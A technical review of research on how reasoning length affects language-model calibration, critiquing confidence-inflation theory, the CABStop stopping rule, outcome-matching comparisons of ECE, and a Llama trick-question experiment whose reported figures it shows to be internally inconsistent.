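Another flaw in confidence inflation is that mean consistency can rise without mean confidence rising. For example, a model's confidence might be 0.9 when at least 60% of its reasoning tokens support the hypothesis, and 0.5 otherwise.

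- With short reasoning, half the answers have a consistency of 0.60 and half have 0.40. Mean consistency is 0.50 and mean confidence is 0.70.
- With long reasoning, every answer has a consistency of 0.55. Mean consistency has risen to 0.55, but mean confidence has fallen to 0.50.

Something like this could happen in practice, because a share calculated over more tokens tends to vary less from one answer to the next. The proposition would hold if confidence rose linearly with consistency, but that isn't one of the theory's assumptions. In the paper's appendix, expected consistency is a fixed number for each hypothesis, so it wouldn't grow with length.

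### Evidence on whether models lock in

The theory could still be roughly right about how language models behave, but its strictest version, in which the first step determines the answer, does not fit the evidence. *The Last Word Often Wins* (2026) stopped a model after each reasoning step and asked for its answer. Of the questions the model eventually got right, it answered only 3.5% correctly after the first step.

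Scalena, Candussio and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond the Commitment Boundary*, found that models do commit to an answer, but usually later. They cut the reasoning of three open-weight models after every sentence and forced an answer each time. Confidence, measured by token probability, tended to jump at a single sentence. In OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b, the largest jump was typically 4.6 times the second largest. This jump came after 43–68% of the reasoning tokens, depending on the dataset, while Google's Gemma model often settled after 13–23%.

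Before the jump, the models often favoured other answers and then dropped them. After it, the final answer's probability barely changed, even when the later reasoning included doubts about the answer or rechecks of it. Scalena and colleagues also altered 20% of the numbers in gpt-oss-20b's reasoning on competition mathematics. The final answer stayed the same in 61% of runs when the altered numbers came before or at the jump, and in 95% when they came after it.

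Confidence jumps once and then stays flat in this kind of lock-in, whereas in the kind Hiremath and Hiremath describe, it grows with each supporting token. Mean confidence over many questions could still rise gradually if the jump comes at different lengths for different questions. But Scalena and colleagues kept only cases in which reasoning greatly raised the probability of the correct answer, so their sample leaves out the most relevant case, a wrong early guess that persists.

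*The Image Still Has a Say* (2026) examines that case in Qwen2.5-VL-7B, a small model that processes both images and text. In 33.8% of its mistakes on multiple-choice questions, the wrong option took the lead by the midpoint of the reasoning and kept it, which is consistent with an early lock-in. In the other mistakes, the wrong option took its final lead later.

Some decisions form even earlier. In *Therefore I am. I Think*, Esakkiraja, Akhiyarov and colleagues (2026) used a small classifier on models' activations to predict whether the models would call an external tool, sometimes before the first reasoning token. When the researchers changed the decision by altering those activations, the reasoning that followed often justified the new decision. This is close to what we would expect from lock-in, but choosing whether to use a tool may be quite different from solving a problem.

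There is also evidence that longer reasoning raises confidence in wrong answers. *Reasoning about Uncertainty* (2025) looked at questions that models got wrong at every level of reasoning. Accuracy on those questions is zero, so ECE equals mean confidence. Mean confidence rose by 7 percentage points for OpenAI's o3-mini and by 2 points for Claude from low to high reasoning. Confidence may also have risen on other questions, where the increase could have been justified.

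*Multiple Choice Questions* (2025) found that reasoning before answering raised confidence in both right and wrong answers, but more in wrong ones. This may be partly because wrong answers start with lower confidence and have more room to rise. In *The Cost of Reasoning* (2026), which tested models that read images and text, the answer's probability rose at nearly the same rate for right and wrong answers as the reasoning progressed.

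In *Balancing Classification and Calibration Performance in Decision-Making LLMs*, Yaldiz, Spiliopoulou and colleagues describe an experiment that helps explain why token probability behaves this way. They replaced a model's reasoning with reasoning from another question that led to a different option. Three Qwen3 models switched to the new option in 92% to 100% of cases and still gave it a probability close to 1. The answer token mostly reflects the conclusion of the preceding text. Stated confidence may respond differently, because a model writes it in reply to a separate request.

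A milder kind of lock-in appears on open-ended questions. He, Shirado and colleagues (2025), in *Martingale Score*, had another model rate how strongly each reasoning step supported a claim, then fitted a straight line:

change in belief = M × earlier belief + constant

If a reasoner updates its beliefs rationally, its current belief should not predict the direction of the next change, so M should be zero. M was positive in 51 of 54 setups with step-by-step reasoning, so beliefs tended to move further in the direction they already leaned. On forecasting questions, M averaged 0.037 per step. At that rate, a belief of 0.9 would move upward by about 0.015 more per step than a belief of 0.5.

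A positive M isn't always harmful, because a model that starts out too cautious should move away from 0.5 as it reasons. But in forecasting, the setups with larger M also had worse Brier scores, which suggests that the extra confidence was often unjustified. He et al. did not systematically study models trained with reinforcement learning to reason.

*Test-Time Scaling in Reasoning Models Is Not Effective for Knowledge-Intensive Tasks Yet* (2025) gives an example of such entrenchment on a factual question. At high effort, gpt-oss-20b first expressed uncertainty, then invented details that supported one another, and finally gave a wrong answer. This one example doesn't establish how common the behavior is.

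### How longer reasoning can lower confidence

Longer reasoning can also reveal reasons for doubt. Yoon and colleagues stopped a reasoning model at many points while it answered a question about ancient Athens. Its answer, Cleisthenes, was right throughout, but its confidence rose when it recalled a supporting fact, fell when it considered Pericles, and rose again when it ruled Pericles out. They argue that this kind of exploring and backtracking improves calibration. Removing it from one model's reasoning made calibration worse.

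ECE can fall this way even if no answer changes. Suppose a model gives 100 answers with a confidence of 0.9, and 60 are right. It then compares each answer with an alternative. It rejects the alternatives to all 60 right answers and 10 of the wrong ones, so its confidence in those 70 answers stays at 0.9. For the other 30 wrong answers, it rejects neither option, and its confidence drops to 0.5.

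- Accuracy is still 0.60, but mean confidence falls from 0.90 to 0.78.
- ECE falls from 0.30 to 0.18.
- AUROC rises from 0.5 to 0.875.

If the alternatives had cast equal doubt on the right answers, confidence would have fallen without becoming any better at identifying mistakes.

Guan, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Beware of Reasoning Overconfidence*, studied problems with many solutions, such as listing every course timetable that avoids a clash. They compared a model's confidence that its list was complete with the share of solutions it had found. Models that reasoned briefly often found few solutions but had very high confidence that their lists were complete. When the researchers interrupted a longer reasoning process after different numbers of reflection rounds, more rounds led to more complete lists and lower confidence.

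Guan and colleagues also attribute overconfidence to settling too early on a few lines of thought. Their explanation resembles lock-in, except that in their experiments longer reasoning reduced the problem instead of making it worse. Both accounts can be right if the effect depends on what the extra reasoning contains. Elaborating on the first idea would tend to raise confidence, while searching for alternatives would tend to lower it when the first idea is weak. Consistent with this, Yoon and colleagues found that forcing a model to continue past its usual stopping point did not reliably improve calibration.

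Guan and colleagues and *The Cost of Reasoning* both report that models are less confident when their reasoning is longer. This is weaker evidence than the interruption experiment, because models tend to write more on harder questions. A model could be less confident on those questions even if each additional step made it more confident.

### Training that rewards only correct answers

Developers often train reasoning models by reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards. A model generates answers, a program checks them, and training reinforces the kinds of output that earned a reward. The reward is usually 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, so it doesn't depend on the model's stated confidence. If an answer has a 60% chance of being right, its expected reward is 0.6 whether the model states a confidence of 0.6 or 1.

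Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Binary Rewards*, add the Brier score to the reward, as a penalty for confidence that differs from the outcome. With a 60% chance of being right, the expected penalty for stating a confidence of q is

0.6 × (1 − q)² + 0.4 × q²

If a model has a 60% chance of being right, its expected squared-error penalty is 0.40 when it states a confidence of 1 and 0.24, the lowest possible value, when it states 0.6. The model therefore does best by stating its true chance of being right. In experiments, ordinary reinforcement learning made calibration worse, while adding this penalty improved it.

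Ma, Wen and colleagues (2026), in *Decoupling Reasoning and Confidence*, also report that correctness-only training makes models excessively confident in wrong answers. But they argue that if a calibration goal is simply added, the changes that raise accuracy can conflict with those that reduce calibration error. Damani and colleagues prove that the best possible model under their reward is both accurate and calibrated. Both claims can be true, because the two goals can conflict during training even if a model that satisfies both exists. *Beyond Verbalized Confidence* (2026) likewise concludes that developers have to train for calibration, because a correctness reward doesn't produce it.

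Yaldiz and colleagues complicate the claim that such training causes overconfidence. Qwen3-1.7B was 67.5% accurate on a set of common-sense questions, with an ECE of 0.299, before they trained it on them. Training with a correctness reward raised accuracy to 73.7% and lowered ECE to 0.244. ECE fell slightly less than accuracy rose, which suggests that mean confidence stayed at about 0.97 or 0.98. The model was therefore severely overconfident before this training and remained so afterwards. However, the released model could already reason, so it may have become overconfident in earlier training.

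They also explain that the reward couldn't fix the problem because reinforcement learning can only favour outputs that the model already produces, and the untrained models produced almost no cautious ones. When they sampled 64 answers per question from these models, at least 94% of the answers had a token probability above 0.99. By contrast, directly training the same 1.7B model to predict the correct option, without reasoning, lowered ECE to 0.074 but raised accuracy only to 68.6%.

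This kind of training could explain why a model is overconfident at every budget, but not why ECE falls and then rises. If training leaves confidence near 1 throughout, ECE should fall as reasoning improves accuracy. For ECE to rise again, confidence would have to keep growing after accuracy has stalled.

### CABStop, a proposed stopping rule

Hiremath and Hiremath propose a rule called CABStop, which interrupts reasoning once confidence gets too far ahead of accuracy. It works as follows:

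1. Let the model write a fixed number of additional reasoning tokens.
2. Get its current answer and confidence.
3. Estimate the chance that the answer is right, for example by generating five continuations from this point and taking the share that agree with it.
4. If confidence exceeds the estimate by more than 0.10, stop and return the current answer and confidence. Otherwise continue, up to a maximum budget.

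When the rule stops the reasoning early because the model's confidence is at least 0.10 above the estimated accuracy, it still returns that confidence to the user unchanged. Returning the estimated accuracy instead would be an obvious improvement.

Stopping early can also prevent further reasoning from fixing the problem. Here is how the rule would behave in the three invented cases if it checked at each budget and its accuracy estimate were perfect.

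| Case | Where it stops | Accuracy there | ECE there | Lowest ECE available |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Early gains | Budget 1 | 0.50 | 0.20 | 0.08, at budget 2 |
| Late gains | Budget 2 | 0.55 | 0.25 | 0.07, at budget 4 |
| No gains | Budget 3 | 0.60 | 0.20 | 0, at budget 2 |

It never stops at the best budget. In the late-gains case, it stops at the worst one, just before further reasoning would have raised accuracy by 20 percentage points.

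Hiremath and Hiremath claim that CABStop gives the lowest expected ECE among rules that stop when the gap, or any non-decreasing function of it, first passes a threshold. They assume that confidence never falls and that accuracy is roughly constant beyond B*. Under those assumptions, an earlier stop would do better. For example, if accuracy is 0.72 and confidence rises from 0.78 to 0.80, 0.83 and 0.88, CABStop would stop at 0.83, with a gap of 0.11. A threshold of 0.05 would stop at 0.78, with a gap of 0.06 and the same accuracy. Their argument shows that continuing beyond the stopping point makes calibration worse, but not that the stopping point is the best one.

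Five continuations also give a very rough estimate. Suppose a model's confidence is 0.95, it is right 90% of the time, and each continuation has a 90% chance of agreeing. The true gap is only 0.05, so reasoning should continue. But any disagreement lowers the estimate to 0.80 or less and triggers a stop, which happens in about 41% of checks. Repeated checks make an unnecessary stop more likely.

The opposite failure happens when all the continuations repeat the same mistake. The estimate is then 1, the gap can't be positive, and the model keeps reasoning towards a confident error. Hiremath and Hiremath acknowledge this problem, but it is especially serious under their theory because the continuations all start from the same partial reasoning. If an early hypothesis controls what follows, they should agree whether or not that hypothesis is right.

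Starting each sample from scratch would help only partly. In *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?* (2026), several people ran the same graduate-level science questions on OpenAI's GPT-4.1. Confidence was measured by agreement among samples, and on 28% of the questions the model was confidently wrong in every person's runs. Some of this agreement came from the model's preference for certain positions in the list of options, so shuffling the options between samples might expose some of the mistakes.

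Reasoning may make a model more likely to repeat the same wrong answer across samples. Althoubi (2026), in *Reasoning Concentrates Errors, and Self-Consistency Never Notices*, ran two sizes of Qwen3 eight times per question on five benchmarks, with reasoning on or off. The chance that two wrong answers to the same question matched was higher with reasoning in all ten comparisons. For the smaller model on competition mathematics, it rose from 0.38 to 0.51. Reasoning also reduced the average share of questions on which fewer than half the samples were right, from 37% to 14%. A check based on agreement would therefore have fewer such questions to catch, but the wrong answers on them would be harder to detect.

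Other stopping rules address the problem of repeated checks more directly. *Calibration-Free Early Stopping for Chain-of-Thought Reasoning via E-processes* (2026) accumulates evidence as the model reasons and limits the chance of a false alarm to a chosen level, however many times it checks. It can also give up on a question when more reasoning is unlikely to help, which CABStop can't do. *Conformal Thinking* (2026) sets its thresholds to meet a chosen risk target, and one of them stops the model when its confidence is no longer rising enough. According to *When Does Learning to Stop Help?* (2026), Learn-then-Test can use a finite set of examples to choose a threshold that keeps a specified risk below a target with a stated level of confidence. These guarantees apply to the risk the user specifies, such as the error rate, and don't by themselves make the model's stated confidence calibrated.

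## Comparing calibration fairly across reasoning budgets

Expected calibration error (ECE) can fall at a larger reasoning budget even if the model's confidence is no better at distinguishing right answers from wrong ones. When an overconfident model gives every answer the same confidence, ECE is that confidence minus accuracy, so it falls as accuracy rises. With confidence at 0.95, for example, raising accuracy from 0.60 to 0.80 lowers ECE from 0.35 to 0.15. This helps users, because 0.95 is now closer to the actual accuracy, but right and wrong answers still get the same confidence.

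The same thing happens when confidence varies. Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *When Calibration Rankings Reverse*, consider two models that differ only in how often they are right. Both have the same spread of confidence on their right answers, and likewise on their wrong ones. If every bin is overconfident, each percentage point of extra accuracy lowers ECE by this many points:

1 − (mean confidence when right) + (mean confidence when wrong)

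With means of 0.95 and 0.85, that is 0.90, so ten points of accuracy lower ECE by nine points.

Yang and colleagues then looked for this effect in eight pairs of models or reasoning modes, each tested on five datasets. The difference in accuracy within a pair correlated negatively with the difference in ECE (r = −0.67, 95% interval −0.81 to −0.45), so the more accurate member tended to have the lower ECE. Some negative correlation is inevitable because ECE is calculated from accuracy. If mean confidence never differed within a pair, the correlation would be close to −1.

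### Three ways to match outcomes

To remove the effect of accuracy, Yang and colleagues compare two modes only after making their shares of right answers equal. They do this in three ways:

- **Instance matching** keeps only the questions that both modes got right or both got wrong. This kept 78% of the questions in the median comparison and never less than 55%.
- **Distribution matching** keeps every answer but reweights those of the more accurate mode. If the accuracies are a_high and a_low, each right answer gets the weight a_low / a_high and each wrong one gets (1 − a_low) / (1 − a_high). The weighted accuracy is then a_low.
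- **Candidate matching** pools the two modes' answers to each question, and each mode rates every answer in the pool.

On 2,841 questions from MMLU-Pro, a harder version of the MMLU exam, turning on Qwen3-8B's thinking mode raised accuracy from 70.9% to 85.6% and halved the ECE of its verbalized confidence, from 0.251 to 0.126. If confidence had stayed the same, ECE would have fallen to about 0.104, so confidence probably rose slightly. After distribution matching, however, ECE was slightly higher with thinking (0.261) than without it (0.251).

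Such reversals were common when Yang and colleagues compared thinking with non-thinking modes in Qwen3, and high with low effort in OpenAI's gpt-oss models. With verbalized confidence, the ranking reversed in 60% of comparisons under distribution matching and 50% under instance matching. The highest rate, 65%, came from candidate matching with confidence measured by agreement among samples. Reversals were more frequent when accuracy differed by more than 0.1. Reasoning models' higher accuracy may therefore explain part of the calibration advantage that other researchers have reported for them.

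We would also expect a reversal rate near 50% if thinking made no difference to matched ECE, because chance would then decide which mode had the lower value. Yang and colleagues checked this by resampling the questions. Across the whole study, which also compared small models with large ones, 265 of 720 comparisons reversed, but only 122 of those reversed in at least 95% of the resamples.

### Matching can penalize a calibrated model

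We can test distribution matching by applying it to a perfectly calibrated model. Suppose half of a model's answers have confidence 0.9 and half have 0.7, and its accuracy at each level equals its confidence. Its overall accuracy is 0.80 and its ECE is 0. Matching it to a mode with 50% accuracy gives each right answer a weight of 0.5 / 0.8 = 0.625 and each wrong answer a weight of 0.5 / 0.2 = 2.5.

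| Confidence | Share of answers | Accuracy | Share after matching | Accuracy after matching |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 0.50 | 0.90 | 0.406 | 0.692 |
| 0.7 | 0.50 | 0.70 | 0.594 | 0.368 |

The matched ECE is 0.406 × 0.208 + 0.594 × 0.332 = 0.28, although the model has no calibration error. Suppose the less accurate mode gives every answer a confidence of 0.6 and gets half of them right. Its ECE is 0.10 before and after matching, so this overconfident mode would rank above the perfectly calibrated one after matching.

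This happens because calibration measures how often answers at a given confidence level are right, whereas matching fixes the outcomes and compares the confidence given to right and wrong answers. To connect the two, Yang and colleagues explicitly assume that the confidences of right answers, and those of wrong answers, would stay the same if accuracy changed. This assumption fails for a calibrated model, which would have been less confident about a set of questions if it had gotten only half of them right.

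The same problem arises in forecasting when people judge predictions only after a disaster. *Forecaster's Dilemma* (Lerch, Thorarinsdottir and colleagues, 2015) simulated an ideal forecaster and one whose forecasts were always far too high. Over all cases, the ideal forecaster's average error was 0.64 and the biased forecaster's was 2.51. On the largest 5% of outcomes, the biased forecaster appeared better, with an error of 1.16 against 1.35. The paper also explains that weighting a score by the outcome rewards dishonest forecasts. In the table above, a model with a 0.9 chance of being right would get the best matched Brier score by stating 0.69. *Preventing the Forecaster's Evaluation Dilemma* (2023) recommends grouping forecasts by their predicted value and averaging the outcomes in each group, as ECE already does.

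Instance matching has the same flaw. Suppose a short budget answers 50 of 100 questions correctly, with confidence 0.5 on every question. A long budget answers those 50 and another 30 correctly, with confidence 0.8 on every question. Both are perfectly calibrated on the full set. Instance matching keeps the 50 questions that both got right and the 20 that both got wrong, so both have an accuracy of 0.71 on the remaining questions. ECE on those questions is 0.21 for the short budget and 0.09 for the long one. Distribution matching reverses the ranking, with an ECE of 0 for the short budget and 0.30 for the long one.

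Candidate matching avoids this error because it doesn't select or weight answers by whether they are right. But it measures how well a model rates a pool that includes another mode's answers, whereas a user sees only the model's confidence in its own answers.

The flaw affects real comparisons. On GPQA Diamond, a set of 198 graduate-level science questions, moving from low to high effort raised gpt-oss-120b's accuracy from 64.6% to 81.3%. ECE barely changed, from 0.116 to 0.112, so confidence had risen roughly in line with accuracy. Distribution matching gives the high-effort answers an ECE of 0.261. This doesn't mean that high effort made calibration worse, since a well-calibrated model also becomes more confident when it is right more often.

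Ordinary ECE is the right measure of whether calibration error falls and then rises as the reasoning budget grows, provided researchers report accuracy and mean confidence beside it. AUROC more directly measures whether the model gets better at recognizing its mistakes. It doesn't depend on the share of right answers, but it can change when the mistakes change. If longer reasoning corrects the mistakes that were easiest to recognize, AUROC can fall even though the model is no worse at judging any particular answer.

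Another way to allow for task performance is the ratio meta-d′ / d′, which comes from psychology and which *Quantisation Reshapes the Metacognitive Geometry of Language Models* (2026) applies to language models. d′ measures how well the model performs the task. Meta-d′ is the d′ that an ideal observer would need for its confidence to separate right answers from wrong ones as well as the model's does. The ratio is 1 when confidence is as informative as task performance allows. *Measuring (some aspects of) the metacognition of AI* (2026) found that it was higher for GPT-5 than for DeepSeek-V3.2-Exp, by 0.16 on one task and 0.21 on another. The ratio measures discrimination, so a model can score well on it and still be overconfident on every answer.

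### Missing answers

A small budget may leave many answers unfinished. A researcher who drops those answers scores each budget on a different set of questions.

- At the small budget, it finishes 60 of 100 questions and gets 57 right. Accuracy on those is 0.95, so ECE is 0.
- At the large budget, it gives the same 60 answers and also finishes the other 40, which are harder, getting 20 of them right. Accuracy is now 0.77, so ECE is 0.18.

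ECE appears to rise with longer reasoning even though none of the original answers changed. This effect could produce the rising half of a U-shaped curve without any change in how the model assigns confidence to its answers.

Jiang, Fang and Yu (2026), in *Right, Wrong, or Unfinished*, count right, wrong and unfinished answers separately at every budget. They ran ten model configurations ten times each on 2,787 competition mathematics problems. On one problem, Qwen3-8B gave the right answer after 1,478 tokens in one run, gave a wrong answer after 3,032 in another, and was still calculating when it reached the 4,096-token cap in a third. The weaker configurations mostly failed by giving wrong answers, while several of the stronger ones failed more often by running out of tokens. Dropping unfinished answers would therefore hide a larger share of those stronger configurations' failures.

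The share of missing answers can also differ between experimental conditions. *Retrieved but not ranked* (2026) describes a pilot in which about half of the answers hit the token cap (50–53% with extra context in the prompt, 38.6% without it). In one condition, accuracy was 82.9% among complete answers but 63.6% as originally reported. The researchers discarded the pilot. Raising the cap reduced the share of unfinished answers from 80% to 50% and then 31%, which suggests the answers still unfinished came from harder problems.

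One way to handle missing answers is to calculate the lowest and highest possible accuracy. *Ask, Relax, or Act?* (2026) reports accuracy with every missing answer counted as wrong, then with every one counted as right. Only 185 of its 8,640 responses were missing, so the two figures can differ by at most about 2 percentage points. In the invented example, accuracy at the small budget could be anywhere from 0.57 to 0.97. If the missing answers would also have had a confidence of 0.95, the overconfidence gap lies between −0.02 and 0.38, which is too wide to support any comparison. The range is even wider when more answers are missing, as in Hiremath and Hiremath's experiment, where only 42% of the answers were usable.

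Rerunning unfinished answers with a higher cap, as *Ask, Relax, or Act?* did, recovers many of them. But in a comparison of budgets, doing so would give the hardest questions more reasoning than the stated budget allows.

Errors in extracting answers cause similar problems. Preet, Lin and Patel (2026), in *ReasonLab*, tested a prompt that makes the model work through three practice questions before the real one, with all four answers in the same format. Accuracy was 53.0% when their program read the last answer and 22.5% when it read the first. Long reasoning may also contain several candidate answers, so these errors could increase with the budget. A program can also extract an answer from an unfinished response. *Retrieved but not ranked* excluded one condition because 63.3% of the responses in that condition had stopped at the cap, although the program had read them without difficulty.

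The confidence score can also depend on how a researcher treats missing answers. When Yang and colleagues measured agreement among ten samples, they counted a sample without an answer as a disagreement. If seven samples agree and the other three run out of tokens before answering, confidence is 0.7, even though no sample gave a different answer.

### Budgets that don't change the reasoning

Raising the reasoning budget has no effect on a model that never reaches the smaller budget. Preet and colleagues gave four commercial models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google up to 8,192 reasoning tokens per question. On average, the models used 590 to 1,611 tokens, or 7% to 20% of the budget. Raising the budget from 1,024 to 8,192 tokens added only 0.5 to 2.1 percentage points of accuracy. By comparison, going from no reasoning to the 8,192-token budget added 12.7 points for GPT-5.4 and 2.1 for Claude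 Sonnet 4.

A no-reasoning baseline may also include some reasoning. When Preet and colleagues requested no reasoning from GPT-5, it still reasoned on 18.2% of questions and used an average of 1,369 tokens on those.

Different models can also fail to follow a requested budget in different ways. Kraishan (2026), in *The Long Road to the Same Answer*, studied cognitive biases in language models rather than calibration, but recorded how many tokens each model used at three requested ceilings.

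| Average reasoning tokens at a ceiling of | 1,024 | 4,096 | 8,192 |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.1 | 116 | 118 | 118 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 437 | 575 | 620 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 1,555 | 1,605 | 1,617 |
| Qwen3 (thinking) | 1,321 | 1,440 | 1,436 |

The service that relayed the requests converted GPT-5.1's ceiling into an effort level, and the model did about the same amount of reasoning under all three ceilings. DeepSeek-R1 exceeded the lowest ceiling in 79% of calls and Qwen3 in 52%. Only Claude kept to the ceilings, but it used far less reasoning than the two higher ones allowed.

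Budgets that don't change the reasoning are especially misleading in a search for non-monotone ECE. If three budgets produce the same reasoning, their measured ECEs differ only by chance, so the middle budget is equally likely to have the lowest, middle or highest value. ECE will therefore appear to change direction with probability 2/3. With four such budgets, only 2 of the 24 possible orders rise or fall steadily, so the probability rises to 11/12.

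### Lengths that the model chose

Some researchers compare a model's short and long answers without setting a limit on its reasoning length, which confuses the effect of length with the effect of difficulty. Suppose a model gives every answer a confidence of 0.95. It gets 95% of easy questions right, using about 300 tokens on each, and 55% of hard questions right, using about 3,000. ECE is 0 for the short answers and 0.40 for the long ones, even if the extra tokens made no difference to any answer.

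The link between length and difficulty can be strong. Althoubi found that length alone separated right answers from wrong ones with an AUROC of 0.84 to 0.93 on MATH-500, a set of competition mathematics problems. This held for all eight models tested, including some without reasoning training.

Comparing several answers to the same question controls for question difficulty. *What Characterizes Effective Reasoning?* (2025) found that shorter reasoning was generally more accurate in such comparisons. *To Think or Not to Think* (2026) compared the length of each answer with the average length of the model's correct answers to the same question. Length mattered mainly on questions the model solved only some of the time, where accuracy was highest near or slightly below that average. It made little difference on the easiest and hardest questions.

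But even across runs on the same question, the model determines the length. An early mistake may cause both a longer run, as the model tries to recover, and a wrong answer. To measure the effect of length itself, researchers have to set it, for example by cutting the same chain of reasoning at several points. The result then describes interrupted reasoning, which may differ from reasoning structured to be short from the start.

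### Designing a sound test

A test of how ECE changes with the reasoning budget should report accuracy, the overconfidence gap and AUROC alongside ECE at every budget, and follow these steps:

1. **Use the same questions at every budget.** Choose them before seeing any results, and keep the request for confidence and the bins the same throughout. If a question has to be dropped at one budget, drop it at all of them and report how many were lost.
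2. **Assign the length and check that it changed.** Report the actual number of reasoning tokens at each budget, including their spread. Compare the budgets as assigned, because regrouping answers by the tokens used brings back the problem of chosen length.
3. **Reserve tokens for the answer.** Kraishan added a fixed allowance on top of each reasoning budget after a pilot showed that long reasoning could otherwise cut off the answer.
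4. **Run each question several times at every budget.** Kraishan and Jiang and colleagues both used ten runs.
5. **Count every answer.** Report the shares that were right, wrong, unfinished and unreadable at each budget, with limits for what the missing ones could change.
6. **Resample questions to measure uncertainty.** Draw questions at random with replacement, keep all runs of a drawn question at all budgets together, and recalculate the differences between budgets. Repeat this about 2,000 times, as Yang and colleagues did.

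The last step matters because extra runs don't add new questions. Kraishan made 12,350 calls to seven models but used only 30 scenarios, five for each bias. One instruction reduced a bias on all five of its scenarios, but the result still fell just short of statistical significance (p = 0.057).

To show that ECE falls and then rises as the reasoning budget grows, a researcher needs to show that ECE at the turning point is clearly lower than at both the smallest and largest budgets. The researcher should find the turning point on one half of the questions and test it on the other, as when picking out a model's worst questions. Repeating the comparison with the overconfidence gap is a useful check, because sampling noise doesn't bias the gap.

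The number of questions needed to measure a change in the overconfidence gap between budgets depends on how many answers change. Suppose confidence stays constant, and a larger budget changes 12% of the answers from wrong to right and 8% from right to wrong, which lowers the gap by 0.04. With one run per question, the 95% margin of error on that change is about 0.12 for 50 questions and 0.03 for 1,000. More runs per question reduce the margin only to the extent that the model's answers vary between runs at the same budget.

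## The Llama experiment on trick questions

Hiremath and Hiremath tested how reasoning affects calibration in two Llama models. They put together 47 questions that tempt people into a particular wrong answer, in 21 categories including counting, set theory, probability and spatial reasoning. They avoided standard benchmarks because a model can answer many of those questions by matching surface patterns, and they expected this to hide the effect of reasoning.

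In one set-theory question, 18 students in a class of 30 play football, 15 play cricket and 5 play both, and the task is to find how many play neither. The answer is 2, because 18 + 15 − 5 = 28 play at least one sport. In a syllogism question, all A are B and all B are C, and the task is to decide whether all C are A. The correct answer is no, but it is tempting to answer yes.

### How they ran it

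Llama-3.1-8B answered each of the 47 questions three times at each of four reasoning budgets, with a different random seed each time, for at most 141 answers per budget. Hiremath and Hiremath calculated expected calibration error (ECE) with ten equal-width bins. They lacked the resources to run the larger model, Llama-3.3-70B, at more than one budget and report only its answers without reasoning, so only the 8B results can be used to measure how calibration changes with the budget.

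The experiment set reasoning budgets only through the wording of the prompt, and the paper doesn't report how many reasoning tokens the model used, so the differences in length may have been smaller than intended. In *Inference for Reasoning Models* (2026), Qwen3-8B used 433 reasoning tokens when the prompt set a target of 256 and 735 when the target was 1,024, so a fourfold increase in the target produced only a 1.7-fold increase in length. The Llama prompts described a style of reasoning instead of naming a number. This may control length better or worse, but readers can't check without token counts.

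The follow-up question asked for the model's confidence in "your answer", which may raise the confidence it reports. In *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses*, Sanz-Guerrero, Mager and von der Wense (2026) gave Llama-3.1-8B the same answers either as its own earlier reply or as part of the user's message. When the model stated its confidence as a percentage, answers presented as its own got ratings 8 points higher on MMLU and 30 points higher on GSM8K, a set of grade-school maths problems. Hiremath and Hiremath used the same request at every budget, so this effect could inflate confidence throughout but is less likely to explain differences between budgets.

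### How many answers were usable

Hiremath and Hiremath scored only responses that contained a readable answer and a readable confidence. By their count, 574 of 1,368 responses (42%) qualified. In the others, the model ignored the requested format, declined to answer, stopped before giving a number, or expressed its confidence in words.

The 42% figure (574 of 1,368 calls) is hard to interpret because the total includes some ordinary questions and counts both models at all four budgets, although the paper has no results for the larger model at three of them. The five conditions with results could have produced at most 47 × 3 × 5 = 705 answers to trick questions, and 574 is 81% of that.

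The paper's other sample sizes don't resolve the question. It reports 40–50 usable answers per budget, but 574 answers over five conditions average about 115 per condition. It also reports 8–10 usable answers per category for each model and budget. Across 21 categories, that would be at least 168 answers, but three runs of 47 questions can produce at most 141.

Whether 42% or 81% of answers were usable affects what the experiment can show. Among usable answers, the 8B model's accuracy was 0.461 without reasoning and 0.732 with light reasoning. If 81% of answers were usable at both budgets, accuracy over all 141 answers must lie between 0.38 and 0.56 without reasoning and between 0.60 and 0.78 with light reasoning, so light reasoning would be more accurate whatever the missing answers were. If only 42% were usable at both budgets, the ranges would be 0.19 to 0.77 and 0.31 to 0.89, which overlap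 too much to show which budget was more accurate. Hiremath and Hiremath don't report the share of usable answers at each budget, and they warn that it may have varied.

They also warn that a model may hedge more often when it is unsure. Confident answers would then be overrepresented among the usable ones, which would exaggerate the overconfidence they measured, and they can't rule out that this selection explains part of their main finding. Cacioli (2026), in *Verbal Confidence Saturation in 3–9B Open-Weight Instruction-Tuned LLMs*, found another bias when testing small models, including Llama-3.1-8B, on trivia questions. Unreadable replies were more common when the answer was right (18.8%) than when it was wrong (10.1%). At those rates, a true accuracy of 0.74 would appear as 0.72. This bias is small, but it also makes a model look more overconfident than it is.

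### The reported results

These are the published figures for Llama-3.1-8B. The standard deviation is the variation in ECE across the three seeds.

| Reasoning | Reported ECE | Standard deviation | Overconfidence gap | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.044 | 0.015 | 0.493 | 0.461 |
| Light | 0.104 | 0.034 | 0.249 | 0.732 |
| Medium | 0.050 | 0.049 | 0.336 | 0.653 |
| Heavy | 0.015 | 0.005 | 0.245 | 0.739 |

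The reported ECE more than doubles from no reasoning to light reasoning, then falls at both of the larger budgets. Hiremath and Hiremath call this partial drift because the curve peaks instead of forming a U. ECE might have fallen initially between no reasoning and light reasoning, but they tested no budget in that range.

They attribute the peak to the length of the reasoning. Reasoning for only two or three sentences often fails to expose the trap, so it mostly makes the model more confident in its first guess. Medium reasoning sometimes uncovers the trap and sometimes adds new mistakes, and they connect this to the large variation between seeds. With heavy reasoning, the model tries several approaches and occasionally corrects itself.

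The accuracy and gap columns contradict the first part of this explanation. Accuracy rose by 27 percentage points from no reasoning to light reasoning, while mean confidence rose by less than 3, so the overconfidence gap fell by half.

The paper's practical advice has the same problem. For tasks such as counting and set theory, Hiremath and Hiremath recommend either no reasoning or heavy reasoning rather than a brief chain. But light reasoning was far better than none and almost equal to heavy reasoning in both accuracy and the gap on the whole set. Its accuracy was 0.007 lower than with heavy reasoning, or about one answer in 141.

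### The conflict between ECE and the gap

ECE can't be smaller than the absolute overconfidence gap, as Wenger, Kjellström and Triebel prove in *Non-Parametric Calibration for Classification* (2019). Yet every ECE that Hiremath and Hiremath report is smaller than the corresponding gap. The gap is 2.4 times the ECE at light reasoning and 17 times at heavy reasoning. For the 70B model, the ECE is 0.035 and the gap is 0.155. The reported ECEs and gaps therefore can't come from the same answers under the formula in their paper.

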